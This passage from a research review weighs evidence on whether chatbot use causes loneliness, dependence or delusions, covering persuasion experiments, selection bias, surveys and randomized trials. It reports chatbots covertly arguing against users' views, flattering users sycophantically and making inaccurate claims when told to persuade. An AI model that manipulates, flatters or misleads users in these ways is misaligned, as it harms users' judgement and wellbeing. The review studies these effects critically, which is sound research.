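The information explanation may also account for some of the disagreement between experiments. Havin and Kleinman's bot passed each message to a second model, which shortened it and imitated the user's style. The conversations may therefore have contained little more information than the written paragraphs. Imitating the user's style gave the bot no visible advantage, although such matching is part of the proposed amplification spiral.

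In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to holding information constant. They built an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game around the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport, and their software ensured that everyone saw all five. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. But the share who said they were more likely to act was 29% in both groups.

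This suggests that conversation can add something beyond the facts, but the chatbot and essay groups had only 14 people each, so 79% is 11 people and 29% is 4. The chat could last up to 25 minutes, and participants judged for themselves how much they had changed. Their impressions were not always reliable, since people who played the text game reported learning less than the essay readers did but scored higher on a quiz the next day.

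### Eight weeks of covert argument

Chatbot replies do not seem to be persuasive in themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up in ordinary conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it about ten times as much.

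Both chatbots replied to their users, so the experiment does not compare a conversation with a passive medium. It shows that interactive persuasion can be weak in one form and strong in another. One likely reason is the amount of argument, since an openly persuasive conversation stays on basic income, a subject people may otherwise rarely discuss with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect with that of campaign advertisements, which is also small.

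The result is reassuring about chatbots with a hidden political slant, but less so about a person who raises the same suspicion with a chatbot every night, because those conversations also stay on the subject.

### The missing experiment

None of these persuasion experiments included a group that read someone else's conversation. Adding one would apply the yoked control to chatbots, and adding a group that read the same facts in a static text would show whether the dialogue form matters.

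Suppose researchers recruit people who suspect, but are not very sure, that their colleagues talk about them behind their backs. They put people with similar suspicions into groups of three and randomly assign each member to one of three activities. In one group, Alice discusses her suspicion with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Bella reads Alice's conversation, replayed on her screen at its original speed. Carla spends 20 minutes reading an ordinary article that makes the same factual claims as the chatbot, in the same order, but has no questions, answers or praise. A week later, the researchers measure how certain each person is of her suspicion, how well she has been sleeping and how well she has been getting on with colleagues.

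| Contrast | What differs | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat minus transcript | Taking part, including replies to one's own words | Whether the same words act differently on the person they answer |
| Transcript minus static text | Dialogue, including flattery of somebody else | Whether reading a conversation has an effect beyond its facts |
| Live chat minus static text | Both of the above | The combined effect when the facts and time are equal |

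If average certainty on a 100-point scale were 46 after the live chat, 41 after the transcript and 40 after the article, taking part would add 5 points and the dialogue form would add 1. If all three averages were 46, the chatbot would be no worse than an article with the same content. If certainty were lowest after the live chat, the chatbot's replies would be protective, perhaps because they responded to Alice's exhaustion and addressed the doubt that was troubling her. Another group that read nothing on the subject would show whether all three formats raised or lowered certainty.

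The contrast between transcript and text could be larger than expected. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people changed their attitudes more after watching another AI in the chat accept advice. Bella might likewise become more certain because she sees the chatbot convince Alice.

Comparing live chat with a transcript has the weakness of any yoked control, because the conversation is tailored to only one of the two participants. Alice's chatbot discusses her office, but Bella, who reads the transcript, works somewhere else. Recruiting people with similar suspicions reduces this problem but can't remove it. Alice also has to put her suspicion into words, which could strengthen it even if nobody answered. To check for this, researchers could ask some readers to type a response after each message and give them no reply.

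Fixing the time at 20 minutes would hide any harm that comes from keeping people talking, so a second version could let everyone stop when they liked. The researchers should also test more than one chatbot, since some question a user's suspicions and others agree with them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 4,700 across all three groups. For 0.2 SD, about 390 in each would be enough. Both sample sizes are well within the range of the persuasion experiments. For ethical reasons, the researchers would have to use mild suspicions and a chatbot already on the market, with someone ready to step in.

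### Why changed opinions are a poor measure of harm

Persuasion experiments usually ask a chatbot to move people away from what they think. This may work quite differently from the main fear about AI-associated delusions, which is that a chatbot will agree with people and make them surer. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken participants' political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. This counts somewhat against the amplification spiral, but political opinions held for years may have little room to grow stronger, unlike a new suspicion about a neighbour.

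A change of opinion can also benefit the person. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average. A chatbot that can answer a person's particular reasons could use that ability to weaken a false belief or to support one. Its arguments may also be false. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to supply facts made it more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims.

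A shift in opinion can also fade or have little effect on what people do, whereas a delusion lasts and affects how a person lives. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments after 5 to 10 months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Noels and colleagues mention a study of environmental advocacy in which neither a chatbot nor static text significantly changed what people said they did.

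Some of the suspected harms do not involve persuasion. A student can lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come to depend on a chatbot without changing any opinions. Month-long trials of chatbot use are better suited to detecting these harms than persuasion experiments are. The persuasion experiments also mostly used paid volunteers who talked about public policy for a few minutes.

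## Whether more use means more harm

Reports of delusions and dependence usually involve people who talked to a chatbot for hours a day over weeks or months, and several studies find that the heaviest users are the worst off. A dose-response relation, in which the outcome changes as exposure rises, can be evidence of causation. Lung cancer rates climb with the number of cigarettes people smoke, and Austin Bradford Hill counted gradients like this among the signs that an exposure causes a disease. But smokers and chatbot users both choose their own dose, and if people already at higher risk choose to use more, a gradient can appear even when the exposure has no effect. This is one reason the case against smoking needed other evidence too.

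### A gradient without an effect

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot and 5% of them are vulnerable to a mental health crisis. Each year, 2% of the vulnerable people have a crisis, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. The chatbot does not change either risk, but 40% of the vulnerable people are heavy users, compared with 8% of the rest.

| | Vulnerable | Everyone else | Crises in a year | Rate |
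|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 heavy users | 20,000 | 76,000 | 400 + 38 = 438 | 0.46% |
| 904,000 light users | 30,000 | 874,000 | 600 + 437 = 1,037 | 0.11% |

Heavy users have four times as many crises per person as light users, although the chatbot caused none of them. The whole difference arises because about 21% of heavy users are vulnerable, compared with 3% of light users.

Adding more levels of use makes the pattern look even more convincing. If the heaviest users include 10% of the vulnerable people and 0.5% of the others, their rate is 1.05%, compared with 0.39% for the other heavy users and still 0.11% for the light users. On a graph, these rates would look like a steep dose-response curve.

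Selection can even make a helpful chatbot look harmful. If heavy use halved everyone's risk, heavy users would have 219 crises instead of 438, but their rate would still be twice that of light users.

Researchers can remove the false gradient by comparing vulnerable heavy users with vulnerable light users, since both have a rate of 2%, but they have to know who is vulnerable. If a questionnaire identified only half of the vulnerable people and researchers excluded that half, the remaining heavy users would still have 3.3 times the rate of the remaining light users. A study that "controls for mental health" with a short questionnaire may therefore leave most of the false gradient in place.

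The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't show that selection explains any real gradient.

### Surveys of users at one time

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the correlation.

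A large sample makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but it doesn't show how large the gap would have been without AI. Another of Gallup's findings makes reverse causation plausible. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. If loneliness leads young people to scroll, it may also lead some of them to open a chatbot.

Among people who already use AI socially, those with a closer relationship to it are not clearly much lonelier. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 British and American users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who felt a close bond with it. Users with closer bonds felt that the AI gave them more care and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Like Gallup's survey, the study measured people at one point in time, and they had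 chosen their own relationship with AI, so it is no stronger as evidence that a close bond is harmless than Gallup's survey is as evidence of harm.

Selection and susceptibility are also hard to separate in a single survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The headline suggests susceptibility, meaning that companions have a larger effect on people with few friends. The result may also reflect selection, if people with few friends seek emotional support mainly when their lives are going badly and their well-being would be low even without a chatbot.

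### What OpenAI could see

Survey respondents have to remember how much they use a chatbot, whereas OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT aloud. They compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of this mode on at least one day, with voice users picked at random.

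Power users' conversations generally contained more signs of loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional content. Most conversations were fairly neutral or about practical tasks.

The two groups' answers to a short survey differed much less. Of the 4,076 people who responded, 1,743 were power users. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did, and they reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. Phang and colleagues warn that people chose whether to answer. The survey also appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while the voice mode had at first been available only on phones, so some of the heaviest voice users may never have seen the survey.

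A lonely person has more reason to talk about being lonely and may also talk for longer, so signs of loneliness in a conversation are not evidence that the conversation caused it. The method of counting can also make longer conversations more likely to be classed as emotional. In the trial that accompanied this study, the software marked a conversation as emotional if it marked any one of its messages as emotional. If every message had a 1% chance of being marked, the software would mark 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of conversations with 100. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis.

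### Assigned use and chosen use

In the accompanying trial, researchers assigned part of the exposure and left the rest to the user. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

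The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse.

Both results come from the same people in the same month, but only the first is based on random assignment. The second is the same kind of evidence as a survey, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Fang and colleagues randomized the mode and the type of conversation but not the number of minutes, so the lack of a difference between the assigned groups doesn't show that more use is harmless. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

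The trial could also have missed a modest difference between voice and text. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. That difference is more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook in the large deactivation experiment.

Fang and colleagues described the voice results differently in the first version of the paper, from March 2025. They reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that this advantage faded among heavy users. In their own summary of the trial, Phang and colleagues associate voice with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". But comparing people who used the chatbot for equally long can make voice appear to have an effect when it has none, because the assigned mode can influence how long people use the chatbot.

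Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone spend twice as long with the chatbot. Sociable people, who score 40 for loneliness, type for 5 minutes a day or talk for 10. Isolated people, who score 60, type for 10 minutes or talk for 20. Among those who spend 10 minutes a day, the voice users are the sociable people and the text users are the isolated ones, so voice appears to reduce loneliness by 20 points. This may not be why the reported result changed, but it is a good reason to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text instead.

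### Following people for a year

Repeated surveys let researchers compare each person with their own usual level, which a single survey can't do. Someone who has always been prone to depression was prone to it in both March and June, so that trait alone can't explain why they were lonelier in June. This comparison accounts for the permanent kind of vulnerability in the million-user example, but not for causes that change over time, such as losing a job.

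The time between surveys also matters. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Suppose a student opens a chatbot on lonely nights, sleeps badly and feels lonelier the next day. This cycle may repeat dozens of times before the next survey, and researchers can't tell from two measurements months apart which part of it came first.

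Folk and Dunn's mixed results may also depend on how they measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later isolation on a single question, but did not predict a drop on a broader measure of social connection, which they describe as more stable. A stable measure is less sensitive to one bad day, but it is also less likely to change within a few months, even if chatbot use is causing some harm. The lack of a significant drop is therefore only modest reassurance.

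Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it intensively a year later. They also tended to use it more for companionship and to confide in it more.

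Initial use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. After adjusting for initial well-being and for use at follow-up, people who had initially used the app one SD more intensively than average scored 0.03 SD lower in well-being (p = 0.51). This p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.06 SD, which is compatible with modest harm or a small benefit.

Zhang and colleagues did find indirect links. Early use predicted continued use, which went with lower well-being. This connection seemed to run mainly through less time spent with others in person. People whose use was one SD more intense at follow-up spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of that time went with about 0.14 SD more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02 SD.

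These links are very small, and the evidence for them is weaker than one might expect from a year-long study. Zhang and colleagues measured continued use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Displacement is still a reasonable explanation, but the data would look much the same if people had become depressed during the year, withdrawn from friends and then turned to the app.

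Selection can also continue after people start using a chatbot. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. If people tend to quit when their lives improve, those who remain will be worse off than those who left, even if the app has no effect on anyone. Another 743 people answered only the first survey, and they may have done better or worse than those who answered both.

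### A dose chosen by researchers

Random assignment can prevent users from selecting their own dose. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used it to vary the intensity of a chatbot's "relationship-seeking" behaviour. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, and gradually discloses more about itself, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

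The researchers controlled this behaviour from inside the model, a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a set of adjustments to those numbers, called a steering vector, that made friendly replies more likely and distant ones less likely. They could then multiply the adjustments by a chosen amount:

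- At −1 and −0.5, the chatbot avoided a relationship.
- At 0, it behaved as it normally would.
- At 0.5 and 1, it sought a relationship.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but a user can often undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. The steering vector resisted such requests. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's relationship-seeking rose steadily with the multiplier, and its replies remained coherent.

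The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of the five levels. They also randomized whether the chatbot had a memory of previous conversations, and whether people discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy. Participants talked with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who started finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and then completed a survey roughly a month later.

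### Attachment peaked at a moderate level

People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they were 6 points sadder that the week's conversations had ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things.

But attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the chatbot may have seemed intrusive or fake. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A trial with only a normal and a very warm chatbot would have missed the peak between them. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, so making a chatbot like that somewhat warmer might increase attachment, while making it much warmer might not.

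The trial also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, knowing that the researchers were about to shut it down. About 44% said goodbye, though they may have done so partly out of politeness. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, but it was also fairly high for the coldest one, so the relationship-seeking versions did not have a significantly higher rate overall.

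People found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time, and their advantage over the relationship-avoiding versions fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. But people became sadder about the conversations ending, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern researchers have described in addiction. The sadness in the final week could also be an ordinary reaction to the end of a month-long routine.

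### No effect on emotional or social health

The extra attachment did not lead to better or worse health over the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into scores for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and well-being) and social health (mainly loneliness and social connection). The relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better immediately after talking with a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this advantage shrank over the month.

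These intervals are narrow. For emotional health, they exclude an average harm or benefit larger than about 0.05 SD, a smaller change than the improvement from leaving Facebook. But the comparison is between a warm chatbot and a cold one, so both could have been better or worse than no chatbot.

The result also provides some evidence about sycophancy, because relationship-seeking made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of multipliers. If more sycophancy of this kind quickly damaged the average person's mood, the relationship-seeking groups would probably have done worse. The trial is much less informative about delusions, because its participants came from the general population, chose from menus of ordinary topics and completed no measure of delusional belief. Like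 the other studies here, it also had far too few participants to detect rare outcomes.

Discussing emotional topics slightly lowered people's emotional health. At the end of the month, they scored 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11 lower), a difference that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal conversations, but their trial was too small to detect a difference of this size, so the two results don't conflict.

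Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity to improve emotional health rather than a direct harm. People who had them ended up with about the same emotional health as people in the separate trial, who had only one session, while people who discussed policy did better. This interpretation is less secure than the 0.06 SD difference because participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

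Memory mostly had no significant effect, even though people noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people gave an average score of 84 out of 100 if it had a memory and 33 if it did not. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, compared with 14 points for relationship-seeking. It had no significant effect on emotional or social health. One possible reason is that people can mistake warmth for memory, since relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalized even when they had no memory. These findings are evidence against a large effect of memory in everyday conversations, but a chatbot that remembered a user's suspicions about a neighbour could have a different effect.

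### One extra dependency profile per 23 people

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends. They assigned people to a "dependency" profile if they liked the chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder about the conversations ending, and 23% fitted it. The most common pattern, at 45%, was a rise in both liking and sadness.

The dependency profile was more common with a relationship-seeking chatbot. For every 23 people who had one instead of a relationship-avoiding chatbot, one more person fitted the profile. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm, and it is 1 divided by the difference in risk:

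1 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.043, or about 4 extra people in every 100

Emotional topics had a similar effect. The combination of a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companion apps, produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot and political topics.

"Harm" and "dependency" are strong words for what the researchers measured. The profile is not a clinical diagnosis and depends on the direction of two trends, so it can include someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 10 to 11. The evidence for relationship-seeking alone is also modest. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The evidence for the combination is stronger (p = 0.002). It is reasonable to conclude that some chatbots can produce an early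 sign of dependence in a minority of ordinary users, but the trial was too short to show whether that sign leads to a real problem.

### Minutes and intensity

"More use" usually means more time, but Kirk and colleagues kept the length of conversations roughly constant and varied how the chatbot behaved. Their participants spent 25 to 50 minutes a week on the daily conversations. The users Sahandi and Banks studied reported an average of about five and a half hours a week with their AI companions, and a student who talks to a chatbot from midnight until two every night spends 14 hours a week. A month of short conversations can't show whether several hours a day would be harmful.

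The two kinds of dose also tend to go together outside a trial. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before the experiment, heavy AI users had 11 times the odds of having used AI for companionship or emotional support. A comparison of heavy and light users therefore partly compares different activities. If heavy users are lonelier, the cause might be the number of hours, the emotional conversations, or neither.

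A warmer chatbot may also lead to more hours of use. After a month, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated themselves 6 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional topics raised these intentions by 7.5 points. A single session had no significant effect a month later. If people act on such intentions, the extra hours could cause harm that a trial with fixed sessions would miss. But people may not act on them, and the participants also found the warm versions less engaging as time went on.

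Testing the effect of time spent with chatbots requires varying that time at random. Researchers could recruit heavy users who agree to a daily limit and randomly assign them to 30 minutes, one hour or no limit. If loneliness fell most under the strictest limit, selection could not explain the pattern. Pushing people towards several hours a day would be unethical, but limits would test much of the same range. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further than a daily limit and randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants completely for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely.

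## Trials that give people a chatbot, change it or take it away

Trials of chatbots can seem to contradict one another because they randomize different things. Some give a chatbot to people who would otherwise do something else, which tests the effect of starting to use one. Others give everybody a chatbot and vary how it behaves. They can show whether flattery matters, for example, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The trial by Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from people who already used them, which tests the effect of stopping. These trials relate to different decisions for the student who chats from midnight until two: whether to install the app, which chatbot to choose, and whether to delete it after a year.

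### Relief that lasts for minutes

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely straight away. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to a 15-minute activity and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
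| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot did about as well as a human stranger. People assigned to do nothing spent 15 minutes without a device, a person or a pet, and became lonelier. The chatbot therefore looks almost 12 points better than doing nothing, but less than 4 points better than YouTube. De Freitas and colleagues say the chatbot helped more than YouTube, and report that loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the YouTube group. That is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups. Their test results imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 8 points for the difference, so the chatbot may have had no advantage over YouTube.

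They also ran a week-long trial in which one group chatted for 15 minutes a day with a companion built on GPT-4 and a control group only reported its loneliness once a day. Over an average session, loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7. The scores after chatting were about 5.5 points lower than the control group's, so the control group averaged about 36. That is almost the same as the chatbot users' average before each session. They seem to have started each day's chat about as lonely as the control group, so the relief had probably worn off overnight. The later journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls the effect "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

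Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups. Without the control group, the researchers could have mistaken this decline for a lasting benefit of the chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, and the main analysis excluded all dropouts.

### Two or three weeks with a chatbot

If the relief from each chat accumulated, people who chatted every day should be less lonely after a few weeks. Guingrich and Graziano tested this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The games were a sensible comparison because both groups typed words alone into an app that rewarded them for coming back.

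Among the 155 people who finished (78 in one group and 77 in the other), the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, so the trial is useful evidence against a large harm or benefit. It would usually miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

On days 7 and 14, Replika users' wish for company, support or someone to talk to was stronger by about half a point on a five-point scale. Using the chatbot may have encouraged them to seek people out, or left them wanting something it couldn't provide. The difference may also have been due to chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes at several times. It was gone by day 21.

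Replika was not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of its users said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing. This is better evidence about people who get a companion app from researchers than about people who seek one out.

The trial found no greater impact on vulnerable participants, but its test could have missed greater harm to them. Guingrich and Graziano asked people how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social lives, then measured how far each answer was from "neutral" in either direction. Someone who found Replika very harmful got the same score as someone who found it very helpful. If Replika had hurt the vulnerable participants and helped the others equally, the comparison would have shown no difference. It also included only 31 vulnerable people and 47 others, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting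 a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on their finding that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported a greater impact on their relationships, usually a positive one. But they did not randomize how human the chatbot seemed, and people who enjoy an app may rate it generously on every question. People who attributed human qualities to the word games also tended to report a greater social impact.

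In the UBC trial, a supportive AI improved students' mood, but only texting a fellow student made them less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. The trial's result is consistent with De Freitas and colleagues' finding that a chatbot could relieve loneliness as well as a stranger over 15 minutes, because the trial lasted two weeks, in which time a stranger can become a friend.

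The chatbot, called Sam, failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the UBC researchers suggest that people become less lonely partly by caring for someone else. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary how much care students could give. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can also invite you to a study group. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Petrova also reports that most participants were not very lonely to begin with, and the UBC researchers say that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older people.

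At least one longer study has found a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion app improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students without it. This result doesn't contradict the trial with word games, because the chatbot had a different purpose from Replika's and the comparison group had no substitute activity.

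### Changing how warm or agreeable a chatbot is

When everyone in a trial has a chatbot, participants need not know which version they have, so their expectations are less likely to produce the result. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people the same language model with one of three sets of instructions. Fifteen minutes with a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and the same time with a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1. A version that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. All three versions gave replies that depended on what the person wrote, so such replies alone were not enough to provide much relief. People also felt more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25).

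Feeling heard may have a downside. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral one used the same model, but a second step removed validating language from its replies.

In one of the shorter studies, people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

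In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics where the chatbot's agreement could do some damage, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. People with the sycophantic version spent no less time with others.

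Ibrahim and colleagues think that people compared their friends with the chatbot. People who used the neutral version felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the difference was 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic version. People with the sycophantic version also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated what they would like to do, after researchers had paid them for three weeks to discuss personal decisions with a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that they stopped asking their friends.

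The finding about satisfaction is fairly good evidence of a small effect. The researchers had planned the measure in advance, though as an exploratory one, and the result remained significant after they adjusted for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022). They also checked in a separate study of 1,099 people whether the sycophantic chatbot turned people against those they had quarrelled with, and found no increase in blame after a single conversation. However, the estimate compares two chatbots, and the neutral one could have produced the gap by making people more satisfied. The result therefore doesn't establish that people would have been happier with their friends if they had used no AI.

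People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the other two, but its effect on their general emotional well-being was no different. This agrees with the steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues, which detected no effect on emotional health. The main effects were not concentrated in people with weaker social ties. This is some evidence against susceptibility, but a trial needs far more people to detect a difference between two groups' effects than to detect an average effect.

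Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. So many people may also choose a sycophantic chatbot outside a trial, which may make their friends seem less satisfying.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days or one day. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

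Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19). A difference of this size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 SD, and more social support, but their emotional state did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The interval for this estimate runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, and only 442 people answered that survey, so the effect may not have grown.

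The statistical evidence for the first estimate is modest. Its p-value is 0.028, and Zhao and colleagues had planned to test loneliness and emotional state without adjusting for running two tests. A simple adjustment would double the p-value to 0.056.

Dropout is a more serious concern. About 14% of the 14-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day control group. The bonus probably explains much of this difference, since it was $80 for staying off AI for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. If the controls who left were the ones becoming less lonely, the control group would look lonelier than it was, and giving up AI would seem to help.

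A rough calculation shows how strong this bias would have to be. If the controls had stayed at the same rate as the other group, about 13.5% of those remaining would have been people who in fact left. To create the whole effect, these people's loneliness would have to have fallen more than that of the controls who stayed, by

0.10 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.7 SD

A gap that large is unlikely, but a gap of about 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they gave more weight to people resembling those who had left, though this weighting corrects only for differences that the researchers measured.

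Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14, so they may have reported what they expected to feel. An extra $74 might also have cheered them up. Either effect would probably have improved emotional state too, but it didn't clearly improve. Expectations and the money are therefore less likely to explain the fall in loneliness, though both remain possible. For example, someone could expect two weeks without AI to be sociable without expecting to enjoy them.

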